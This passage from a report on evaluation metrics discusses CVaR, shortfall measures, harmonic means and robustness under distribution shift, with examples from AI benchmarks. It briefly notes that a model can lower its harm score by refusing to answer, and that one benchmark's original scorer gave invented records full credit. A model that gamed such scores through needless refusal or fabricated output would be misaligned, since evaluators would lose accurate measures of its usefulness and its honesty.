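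Dinçer and colleagues checked the standard error against the jackknife, which recalculates a result with each query left out in turn. The two agreed to three decimal places for all 48 submissions. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because URisk is an average of the adjusted differences, and the jackknife standard error of an average is algebraically identical to the usual one.

Of the eight leading submissions, the top four had significant gains at α = 0, and their URisk wasn't significantly different from zero at α = 10. The other four showed no significant difference at α = 0 but had significantly negative URisk at α = 10. The t test concerns the average, so the gains at α = 0 don't support Dinçer and colleagues' inference that the top four would be highly likely to at least match the baseline on any given new query. If 50 cells followed D's pattern, TRisk at α = 0 would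 be 2.9, a clearly significant gain, even though D would fall below the baseline in 60% of them.

C and D show that TRisk also measures something other than the severity of failures. These values come from the ten cells of the original table.

| α | URisk, C and D | TRisk, C | TRisk, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 5 | −8.0 | −0.79 | −1.29 |
| 10 | −20.0 | −1.13 | −2.15 |

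At α = 10, TRisk is nearly twice as negative for D as for C, even though C's failures are three times as deep. C's losses are concentrated in two cells, so its average loss across similar cells is less certain, and the larger standard error brings TRisk closer to zero. A reader who ranked the systems' risk by TRisk would prefer C, whose failures are rarer and more severe, because there is less evidence about them.

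At very high α, the test stops being useful. TRisk then approaches minus the mean shortfall divided by its standard error, which is −1.58 for C and −3.87 for D. Testing whether the mean shortfall is zero makes little sense when the table already contains shortfalls. For large α, a significantly negative TRisk mostly means that the testers measured the losses precisely.

Because an average can hide large losses on individual queries, Dinçer and colleagues also test queries one at a time. At α = 0, they found significant losses on two queries for uogTrA44xi and on four for qutwb, a weaker submission. One form of their test divides each difference by the system's own standard deviation and flags results beyond ±2, so a loss is harder to flag in an erratic system. C's two 12-point failures each score −12 / 8 = −1.5, so the test would flag neither.

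### Objections to URisk and its relatives

Benham and colleagues object to the names because a high URisk is good and a low one is bad, the opposite of what "risk" suggests in ordinary English. They propose reversing the sign. They also object to the "plus one" in the formula, which makes losses count three times as much as gains when α = 2 and one and a half times as much when α = 0.5. Their version multiplies losses by a single number, so a value of 2 makes losses count twice as much as gains and a value of 0.5 makes them count half as much.

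No value of α is standard either. In ten papers that Benham and colleagues looked at, the settings included 1, 5 and 10 together, 5 alone, 2 alone, and 1 to 4. They suggest α = 1 as a reference point because Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people feel a loss of money about twice as strongly as an equal gain. Benham and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether searchers feel the same about bad results. For most other uses of AI, the weight should depend on the harm a shortfall causes, which could be far more than twice the benefit of an equal gain.

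Their most substantial objection is that URisk penalises every point of loss equally, although users may not notice a small drop in quality. They replaced the straight line with a smooth curve that gives large changes more weight:

s(x) = 1.384x³ − 0.517x² + 0.116x

Here x is the difference from the baseline on a scale from −1 to 1. Under this curve, a loss of 0.5 counts about 20 times as much as a loss of 0.1, instead of 5 times as much. The curve would break the tie between C and D. If each point is treated as 0.01, C's shortfalls would count about 43% more than D's.

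On the 2012 web track, however, the curve hardly changed how systems ranked by URisk, with an agreement of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was much lower for ZRisk (0.32) but rose to 0.94 for GeoRisk, which combines ZRisk with average scores. Benham and colleagues found no evidence that a curved penalty leads to different outcomes, but noted that they had tried only one collection of queries and one measure of quality.

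In their own results, with losses counting double, two of the eight leading systems, DFalah121A and QUTparaBline, beat the baseline under the straight-line penalty but fell behind it under the curved one. None of the eight results was statistically significant under either penalty, so these reversals could be due to chance. But a developer deciding whether to replace the baseline cares whether a system beats it, and comparing rankings can't detect when that changes.

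### The Sortino ratio

Investors often combine gains and shortfalls by division instead of subtraction. The Sortino ratio is the average return above a target divided by the semideviation below that target. For a score table, it becomes:

Sortino ratio = mean difference / semideviation below the baseline

This gives 4 / 5.4 = 0.75 for C and 4 / 3.1 = 1.29 for D, so D ranks higher. The older Sharpe ratio divides by the ordinary standard deviation instead, which gives 0.50 for C and 0.41 for D, so C ranks higher.

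The Sortino ratio is undefined for A and B because its denominator is zero. When the denominator is close to zero, the ratio is defined but meaningless. If one of B's zeros became −1, B's ratio would be 12.3, and if it became −0.1, the ratio would be 126. Hardly any user would notice that difference of 0.9 points in one cell, but it would make B look ten times better.

The ratio also misleads when a system is below the baseline on average, because deeper shortfalls raise the ratio for a given negative mean difference. A system that is 4 points short in every cell has a ratio of −4 / 4 = −1. One that is 12 points short in half its cells and 4 points above the baseline in the rest has the same mean difference, but its ratio is −4 / 8.5 = −0.47, which looks better.

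Cesarone and colleagues avoid division by zero by assuming that every portfolio has some chance of falling below the target. They show that without this assumption, the ratio can grow without limit and the optimisation problem has no sensible solution. The assumption is mild for shares, whose prices can always drop. Applied to AI systems, it would exclude any that met every requirement, as A and B do.

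## Averages of the worst results, minimums and quantiles

Every shortfall measure described so far needs a baseline that someone has to justify. Testers who can't agree on one can instead choose a fixed share of the results, such as the worst 20%, and report how bad those results are. This share is called the tail level.

One such figure is the quantile, which investors call value at risk. To find the 20% quantile, testers sort the results from worst to best and take the one that completes the worst 20%. The worst-fraction average (CVaR) is the average of all the results in that worst 20%, and the minimum is the single worst result. For the four invented systems, at a tail level of 25%:

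| System | Minimum | 25% quantile | Average of the worst 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 8 | −8 |
| D | −4 | −4 | −4 |

These are still differences from the original baseline, but the same calculations work on raw scores. A quarter of ten cells is two and a half, so C's average includes both cells at −12 and half of a cell at 8, which gives (−12 − 12 + 4) / 2.5 = −8.

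C has the best quantile of the four, although its failures are the deepest. Both failures lie below the quantile, so it would still be 8 if C had missed the baseline by 1,000 points in those cells. The minimum reflects the failures, but it depends on only one cell, so it would still be −12 if C had been 12 points short in all ten. CVaR depends on every result in the worst quarter and on no others.

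The minimum also tends to fall as testers run more tests. A system that fails 1% of its attempts has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts and a 99% chance in 500, so minimums are comparable only between systems given the same number of attempts. The minimum of several group averages, such as worst-group accuracy, is less affected by one odd result.

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* is a coding benchmark with 34 tasks on which agents work for up to 20 hours. It runs every model five times per task and reports the best and worst trials beside the mean. On pass-or-fail tasks, the worst of five trials averaged over tasks would be the pass^5 described earlier. FrontierSWE scores its tasks from 0 to 100%, so a worst trial can also show that an agent completed most of the task.

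### CVaR as a shortfall

CVaR contains a mean shortfall, measured from the quantile instead of the baseline:

CVaR = quantile − (mean shortfall below the quantile / tail level)

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, give the example of a system that scores 0 with probability 0.04, 0.5 with probability 0.08 and 1 with probability 0.88. The worst 10% of its results are all the zeros (4% of the total) and enough scores of 0.5 to make up the other 6%, so their average is (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.5) / 0.1 = 0.3. The formula gives the same answer. The 10% quantile is 0.5 and only the zeros fall below it, so the mean shortfall from 0.5 is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, and CVaR is 0.5 − 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.3.

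Like the below-mean semideviation, CVaR takes its reference point, a quantile, from the system's own results. But CVaR is that quantile minus the shortfall below it, so a system that scores 10 points lower everywhere also has a CVaR 10 points lower. Also, raising a score can't reduce CVaR.

A published mean shortfall also limits how bad CVaR can be, because the worst 20% of cells can't contain more shortfall than the whole table. If the mean shortfall is 2.4, the average difference from the baseline in those cells is no lower than −2.4 / 0.2 = −12. C is at this limit because its two failures make up the worst 20%. D's average is −4 because most of its shortfall lies outside the worst 20%.

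### The tail level can reverse a ranking

| System | Worst 20% | Worst 50% | Worst 80% | All cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| D | −4 | −4 | 1 | 4 |

On the worst 20% of cells, C averages −12 and D averages −4. On the worst 50%, C looks better, since it averages 0 and D still averages −4. The worst half of C's cells includes three scores of 8, which offset its two scores of −12. The ranking reverses at a tail level of one third.

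At high tail levels, results above the baseline therefore offset failures, which is the problem that downside measures were meant to avoid. B never falls below the baseline, but it only ties with C on the worst 50% of results and ranks last on the worst 80%, behind both systems that fail. When the tail level equals the shortfall frequency, CVaR averages only the failures and so gives their average depth, which is 12 points for C at 20% and 4 points for D at 60%.

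Testers don't need to choose a CVaR level when one system has the best CVaR at every level, as A does here (all four systems tie when the tail covers the whole table). Otherwise, they should choose the level before they see the results, or publish CVaR at several levels.

CVaR labels are also inconsistent. "CVaR95" usually means the average of the worst 5%, while "CVaR@0.2" means the average of the worst 20%. If the scores measure harm, the highest scores are the worst results. Writing "average of the worst 5%" avoids confusion about both the percentage and which end of the scale is worst.

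### Pass-or-fail results

CVaR is nearly useless when each result is a pass or a fail. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, it is:

CVaR = max(0, 1 − failure rate / tail level)

At a tail level of 5%, a system that fails 3% of the time scores 1 − 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.4. Systems that fail 8% and 40% of the time both score 0, because failures fill the worst 5% of each system's results. A buyer who saw only these zeros couldn't tell that one system fails five times as often as the other.

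The 0.4 is no more informative than the success rate. Bourigault and colleagues prove a general version of this: if results below the maximum score are rarer than the tail level, then

CVaR = [mean − (1 − tail level) × maximum] / tail level

Every result outside the worst 5% has the maximum score, so only results in that tail lower the mean. For a 3% failure rate, the formula gives (0.97 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.4. The proposition also covers tasks with partial credit, provided that more than 95% of results are perfect. For such systems, the average of the worst 5% always gives the same ranking as the mean. It only multiplies the differences by 20, so systems with failure rates of 2% and 3% score 0.6 and 0.4, while their means are 0.98 and 0.97.

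Software can make this worse by taking the shortcut of averaging every result at or below the quantile. In the three-score example, the error is small: the shortcut gives 0.33 instead of 0.3. For the system that fails 3% of the time, the 5% quantile is 1, so every result is at or below it and the shortcut returns the overall average of 0.97. A report of pass-or-fail results should give the failure rate instead.

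CVaR becomes useful again if testers calculate it over tasks instead of attempts. Systems E and F both fail 20% of their attempts, so the worst 20% of attempts average 0 for both. But E succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so its worst 20% of tasks average 0.8, while F never solves its worst 20% of tasks, so they average 0.

Testers can also grade how wrong an answer is, as Bourigault and colleagues did with numerical questions about companies' financial reports. If the correct answer is 100, their scale gives 110 a score of about 0.91, 200 a score of about 0.5, and an unreadable answer 0. However, in 16 of the first 20 questions they tried, all eight of a model's candidate answers had the same score. For the main test, they scanned 312 questions and kept the 50 whose candidates' scores differed by at least 0.25. Even on those, the best way to divide a testing budget was often the same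 for CVaR as for the mean, as the proposition predicts when bad errors are rare.

### Harmful answers from eleven models

Harm ratings are better suited to CVaR because they vary in severity. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave eleven language models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts, drawn partly from an established test of stereotypes. Three language models acted as judges and, without knowing which model had answered, rated each response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and epistemic unreliability (poorly founded claims). The harm score of a response adds up the four ratings after stretching each of them:

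harm score = sum over the four ratings of −log(1 − rating)

Four ratings of 0.2 give a harm score of 0.9, four of 0.5 give 2.8, and four of 0.9 give 9.2. Abhishek and colleagues summarise each model by its mean harm score, its standard deviation (which they call volatility) and the average of its worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts. Higher values are worse on all three measures. The last column below is 5% of the tail average divided by the mean.

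| Model | Mean harm score | Average of the worst 5% | Share of total harm in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.157 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower, and therefore better, mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a worse tail average. Abhishek and colleagues suggest that buyers set a limit on the tail average and exclude any model above it. A limit of 3.6 would exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not Gemini 1.5 Pro.

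This is the only one of the 55 pairs of models that the mean and the tail average rank differently. The paper says the decision between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat flips, but they rank seventh and eighth on both measures. Its abstract also reports more than twofold differences in tail exposure between models with similar averages, but in the published results, any two models whose tail averages differ by a factor of two have means that differ by a factor of at least 2.8. Changing the tail level to 10% or 2.5% also reverses one pair, so the choice between the mean and CVaR affected the ranking about as little as the choice of tail level.

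The tail figures are more useful for finding what goes wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rating was higher for epistemic unreliability (0.117) than for bias (0.100), but in the worst 5% on each dimension, bias was higher (0.737 against 0.663). A developer who looked only at averages would work on poorly founded claims first and might miss that the most severe ratings were for bias. The share of harm in the tail is useful for the same reason. Fixing about 45 prompts would remove over half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total harm score, but less than a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's.

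The size of the gaps depends on the scale. Before the logarithm, the combined ratings for the worst 5% are nearly equal, at 0.995 for Mistral Large and 0.998 for Llama 3.1 405B. After the logarithm, the averages are 5.99 and 8.40. Abhishek and colleagues treat the scores as a way to order responses, not as probabilities of real harm, so a tail average twice as high doesn't mean twice the damage. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested. A model can lower its score by refusing to answer. With only one response per prompt, nobody can tell a prompt that always causes trouble from one that did so by chance.

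### One bad run in fifty

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had to repair their benchmark, ComtradeBench, before either the mean or the CVaR of its scores could be informative. The benchmark tests whether an agent can download trade records page by page from a simulated service that produces errors and duplicates, then clean the records and submit them. In the original version, the benchmark's software retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, and the scorer checked only the form of the submission. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, a script with no language model got 96.8, and a set of invented records earned the same score as the correct set.

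Zhang and colleagues then left these steps to the models and compared the records they submitted with the true ones. The new score, F1, combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of true records that the model submitted. Each of the eight models attempted five tasks ten times, with different random faults, for a total of 50 runs. Besides the mean, the paper reports the minimum, the average of the worst 20% of runs, and the share of runs that score at least 0.9. This share equals one minus the shortfall frequency for a baseline of 0.9.

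| Model | Mean | Runs scoring at least 0.9 | Average of the worst 20% | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 72% | 0.720 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 60% | 0.799 | 0.787 |

GPT-5 has the higher mean and reaches 0.9 more often, while Claude Haiku 4.5 has the higher minimum and the higher average over the worst 20% of runs. The worst 20% of 50 runs is ten runs, and the whole difference there comes from one GPT-5 run that scored 0. GPT-5's other nine average 7.2 / 9 = 0.80, the same as Haiku's worst ten.

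That zero came from a task that mixes several kinds of fault. In ten runs on it, GPT-5 had six perfect scores, three scores of 0.81 and the zero, while Haiku scored about 0.82 every time. Haiku therefore reached 0.8 in every run and GPT-5 in nine, but only GPT-5 ever reached 0.9, which it did in six runs. CVaR and the minimum favour Haiku here, so they would be a poor basis for choosing a model if the user needs 0.9.

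GPT-4o also has a minimum of 0, but its failure was much more common. On the task with duplicate records, it started by requesting page 0, although the pages are numbered from 1. In 14 of 30 follow-up runs, it tried page 1 after a few rejections and solved the task. In the other 16, it kept requesting page 0 and finally submitted nothing. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0 in all 50 of its main runs. The minimum is therefore the same for a model that failed completely once, one that failed completely on about half its attempts at a task, and one that never succeeded.

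Zhang and colleagues call the minimum an estimate of the floor in deployment. If this estimate is wrong, it is too high, because the true floor is at or below the worst observed result. Haiku's minimum of 0.787 over 50 runs doesn't rule out a score of zero on the next run.

### Harmonic means

Some averages give bad results extra weight without setting a tail level. The harmonic mean is the number of results divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

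harmonic mean = N / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x_N)

For scores of 1 and 0.25, the ordinary mean is 0.625 and the harmonic mean is 2 / (1 + 4) = 0.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When Haiku submitted no wrong records but found only 70% of the correct ones, its F1 was 0.82, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.85.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a harmonic mean to score coding agents on 498 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a widely used Python library and a slow program that relies on it, and must make the library faster without breaking its tests. The score on a task is the agent's speedup divided by a human expert's. If the expert made the program 5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the score is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24. A patch that breaks the tests counts as no speedup, and no score can go below 0.001.

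A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum of reciprocals. A ratio of 2 adds 0.5, and even an enormous speedup lowers the sum by less than 1 compared with matching the expert. A ratio of 0.01 adds 100, and a ratio at the floor adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and had a ratio at the floor on one would score 498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33, about the same as an agent that reached a third of the expert's speedup on every task. The ordinary mean of the first agent's ratios would be 0.998.

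Real results come close to this extreme. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined eight public submissions that used the same agent software with different models. Depending on the submission, the worst 10 of the 498 tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum of reciprocals, and the single worst task accounted for 6.3% to 33.6%. The 33.6% came from the submission using Claude Opus 4.5, which had a ratio of 0.00134 on one task. If it had matched the expert on that task and its other results had stayed the same, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34.

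Ma and colleagues introduced the floor to stop near-zero ratios from dominating the score, but a floor of 0.001 is evidently too low to do that. Chen and colleagues tried a floor of 0.5, which limits the extra penalty for a bad task to 1, the same as the limit on the reward for a good one.

| Model | Official score and rank | Score and rank with a floor of 0.5 | Median ratio | Tasks on which it beat the expert |
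|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 (1st) | 0.904 (3rd) | 0.986 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 (2nd) | 0.867 (5th) | 0.950 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 (3rd) | 0.952 (1st) | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 (4th) | 0.944 (2nd) | 1.004 | 259 |

Six of the eight ranks changed. The median ratios also show that the official scores misrepresent typical performance. Ma and colleagues write that agents achieve less than 0.23 times the expert speedup on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.155 even though it beat the expert on more than half of the tasks.

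There is still a good argument for the harmonic mean. The ratio on a task is the running time of the expert's version divided by that of the agent's. If each expert version takes one second, the sum of reciprocals is the total time in seconds that the agent's versions take, and the harmonic mean is the experts' total time divided by the agent's. For someone who runs all the programs and pays for the time, one program that takes 1,000 seconds outweighs hundreds that take one second each. Ma and colleagues also wanted a score that would keep rising after agents overtake experts. A post by the benchmark's makers, published by OpenHands (2026), which makes the agent software, adds that pass-or-fail scoring doesn't suit this work because the code is already correct and only the size of the speedup matters.

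But the expert's programs don't all take the same time, so the comparison of totals holds only for an imaginary workload in which they do. It is harder to defend making the penalty for a broken patch depend on how much the expert sped up the program. If the expert made it twice as fast, a broken patch gets a ratio of 0.5 and adds 2 to the sum, but if the expert made it 700 times as fast, an equally broken patch adds 700. In both cases the tests would reveal the fault and the owner could keep the old code, so a ratio near the floor needn't mean that the agent made anything slower.

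The scoring rule also affects which agents look best. GSO, a similar benchmark with 102 tasks, counts only correct patches that at least match the expert. GPT-5 ranks seventh of the eight agents on GSO but second on SWE-fficiency. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.45 to 0.76. The scoring rule therefore explains some of the disagreement, and differences between the tasks presumably explain the rest.

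Chen and colleagues don't recommend 0.5 as the right floor. It has its own drawback, because it scores a patch that gets half the expert's speedup the same as one that gets almost none. They accept that heavy penalties suit some users. A company that installs patches automatically has reason to care about the worst ten tasks. A programmer who times every patch before accepting it can discard the bad ones, and would learn more from the median.

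## Summaries of performance under distribution shift

Readers of a report on distribution shift usually want to know how much worse a system gets when conditions change, as well as how it compares with a baseline. Research papers call the familiar conditions in-distribution (ID) and the shifted ones out-of-distribution (OOD). The simplest summary is the drop:

drop = familiar average − shifted average

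| System | Familiar average | Shifted average | Drop | Mean shortfall, familiar | Mean shortfall, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

B, C and D all drop by 8 points, so the drop alone doesn't show that B only loses its lead over the baseline while C and D end up below it. Reporting the mean shortfall separately for each condition is more informative because it shows that all of C's shortfall appears under the shift, whereas a third of D's was already there in familiar conditions.

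A system that fails everything in both conditions has an accuracy drop of zero. Even when two systems are both useful, the worse one can have the smaller drop. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The first drops by 5 points and the second by 14, but the second is more accurate in both conditions. A report therefore needs both accuracy under shift and the gap between conditions, which the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as separate measures.

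A model's score may drop partly because the new questions are harder. Taori and colleagues relied mainly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on newer test sets with compatible labels. People do about as well on one of these, ImageNetV2, as on the original, so harder photographs probably do not explain the models' lower scores.

For language models, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) divides real user prompts into familiar and shifted sets in 192 ways, then compares models fine-tuned on the familiar prompts with models fine-tuned on the shifted ones as a control. If a model falls from 80% on familiar prompts to 60% on shifted ones, and a model fine-tuned on shifted prompts scores only 65% on them, then about 5 of the 20 points lost come from unfamiliarity. The other 15 would be lost even with training on shifted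 prompts.

### Averages over several shifts

Testers often average results over several shifts, so the average depends on which shifts they chose. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with realistic shifts, such as new hospitals, new cameras and later years. They included only shifts that substantially lowered performance and left out others, including one that tested object recognition for self-driving cars in new places. The average drop over the ten datasets would therefore overstate how much a typical shift lowers performance.

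Artificial shifts are easy to produce, so they can outnumber natural ones in an average. An average over twenty kinds of noise and one new hospital would mostly reflect performance under noise. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

### Corruption error

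Averages over artificial shifts often use a reference model to adjust for difficulty. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, added 15 types of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. They compared every model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

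corruption error = model's total error over the five levels / AlexNet's total error over the same levels

The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. VGG-11, a later network, scores 93.5, so it beats AlexNet on average, but scores 107 on pixelated images. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) gives AlexNet's error on those images as 71.8%, which puts VGG-11's at about 77%, a shortfall of 5 points from the AlexNet baseline. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a mean of 104.4, slightly worse than AlexNet's, but its error on heavily compressed JPEG images is about 21 points higher.

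Like other kinds of rescaling, dividing by AlexNet's errors changes how much each task counts. AlexNet gets 56.5% of the brightened images wrong and 92.3% of those with impulse noise (random bad pixels), so one percentage point of error counts 1.6 times as much for brightness as for impulse noise.

A second version replaces each error with its increase over the error on clean images:

relative corruption error = model's average increase in error / AlexNet's average increase in error

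Corruption error and relative corruption error can rank networks differently. With Gaussian noise, the newer network ResNet-50 gets about 71% of images wrong and AlexNet 89%, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 80%. But ResNet-50's error rises by 47 points from 24% on clean images, while AlexNet's rises by 45 from 43.5%. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is therefore about 104%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. AlexNet's error had less room to rise because it started higher. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that relative robustness barely changed between the two generations of networks. ResNet-50 is still the better choice for noisy photographs because it gets fewer of them wrong.

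### Worst groups and low percentiles

Overall accuracy can drop even if a system doesn't get worse on any group. Suppose a model is right for 90% of a majority group and 50% of a minority. If the minority makes up a tenth of the cases, overall accuracy is 86%. If the two groups become equally common and accuracy within each stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 70%. Koh and colleagues call this change in proportions a subpopulation shift, and distinguish it from shifts to hospitals, cameras or users that were absent from the training data.

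For subpopulation shifts, they usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the groups' accuracies, so it can't fall below 50% for any mix of the two groups above. In one of their examples, a model that identifies land use from satellite images is 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa, its worst region.

Some datasets have too many groups for the minimum to be a sensible summary. For product reviews, where each reviewer is a group, WILDS uses the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Like any quantile, this figure stays the same whether accuracy for the reviewers below it is 60% or 0%.

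The guarantee about mixtures covers only the groups that the testers defined. A system could do worse on a new group, or on a subgroup of a defined group, than on any of the defined groups. If the testers treat the two conditions in the invented example as groups, B, C and D all have a worst-group score of 0, because averaging over the shifted condition hides C's and D's failures.

### Accuracy on the line

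Some summaries compare a system's result under shift with the result predicted from other systems' scores. They rely on a finding called accuracy on the line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy under shift against its accuracy in familiar conditions. On most of their datasets, the points lay close to a straight line, so models that did better in familiar conditions also did better under shift.

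| Familiar data | Shift | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | A newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

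An R² of 1 would mean every point was exactly on the line. Neural networks, random forests and nearest-neighbour methods work in very different ways, but they followed the same line on CIFAR-10. Training a model for longer or on more data of the same kind moved it along the line.

The line is straight only after a transformation. Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy with the probit function, the inverse of Φ, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If the slope is 1 and a model with 80% familiar accuracy gets 60% under shift, for example, the line is:

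predicted accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) − 0.588)

| Familiar accuracy | Predicted accuracy under shift | Predicted drop |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47.5% | 22.5 points |
| 80% | 60.0% | 20.0 points |
| 90% | 75.6% | 14.4 points |
| 95% | 85.5% | 9.5 points |

On this line, more accurate models have smaller drops without any special resistance to the shift. If a developer reports that a new model drops 14 points where the old one dropped 20, the new model may only be more accurate in general.

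### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to separate these two kinds of improvement:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy the line predicts

Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% in familiar conditions and 63% under shift. The line predicts 60% under shift, so the model's effective robustness is +3 points, and it counts as robust even though its accuracy fell by 17 points. If the requirement is 70% under shift, the model misses it by 7 points. A second model that falls from 90% to 75% has an effective robustness of −0.6 points, but it meets the requirement and is 12 points more accurate under shift than the first. Effective robustness measures whether a training method departs from the usual trend, which matters more to researchers than to buyers.

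B, C and D would have the same effective robustness whatever the line, because the formula uses only the familiar and shifted averages.

A model can gain effective robustness by getting worse in familiar conditions, so Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, which is a specially trained model's accuracy under shift minus that of the same model without the special training. The two measures gave different results for adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. On a test of whether classifiers stay correct across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. For the ResNet-50 models among them, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, meaning that adversarial training had lowered their accuracy on the same test.

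Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On the newly collected test sets, three of the best results were 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1 points above the line, while another model, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below it.

Effective robustness also depends on which test counts as familiar. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, looks unusually robust when ImageNet is the only familiar test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) uses several familiar tests at once to account for differences in training data, and CLIP's advantage disappears. The same problem arises when developers keep a language model's training data secret, because outsiders can't tell which test is familiar.

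### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to their own result. Among models that detected tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. Accuracy at familiar hospitals was therefore almost no help in choosing among those models for the new one. Averaging over ten training runs of each model barely narrowed the spread.

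The relationship can even reverse, with models that do better in familiar conditions doing worse in new ones. For example, the more a model relies on grass to recognise cows, the better it may do on cows in fields and the worse on cows on a beach. Teney, Lin and colleagues found this pattern in the tumour data and in four of five further datasets (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*). They retrained the last layer of pretrained networks for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, extra passes raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals slightly and lowered it at the new one.

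They argue that earlier studies missed such reversals because they compared too narrow a selection of models. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks on one graph, their own reversal disappeared too. Developers normally keep the version that scores best on familiar data. On data like these, they would discard the versions that would do best under shift.

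When the mix of groups changes, the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can be a curve rather than a line. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which one group typically supplied 90% of the familiar data and half of the shifted data. In some ranges, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. With those shares, if majority accuracy rises by 2 points and minority accuracy falls by 10, familiar accuracy rises by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points, while shifted accuracy falls by 4.

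Theory gives some guidance about when to trust the line. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2024) proves for simplified models that better performance on familiar data implies better performance on shifted data under certain changes in the inputs. But different families of models can follow different curves, so a line fitted to one family may mispredict another. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can make the slope negative.

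### OODSelect

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, investigated whether the linear relation between familiar and shifted accuracy can hold for a whole test set but fail on a large part of it. For one task, deciding whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, they trained 1,800 models on four collections of X-rays and tested them on a fifth, from a different institution. The models' accuracy on familiar X-rays had a correlation of about 0.86 with their accuracy on all 71,433 new ones.

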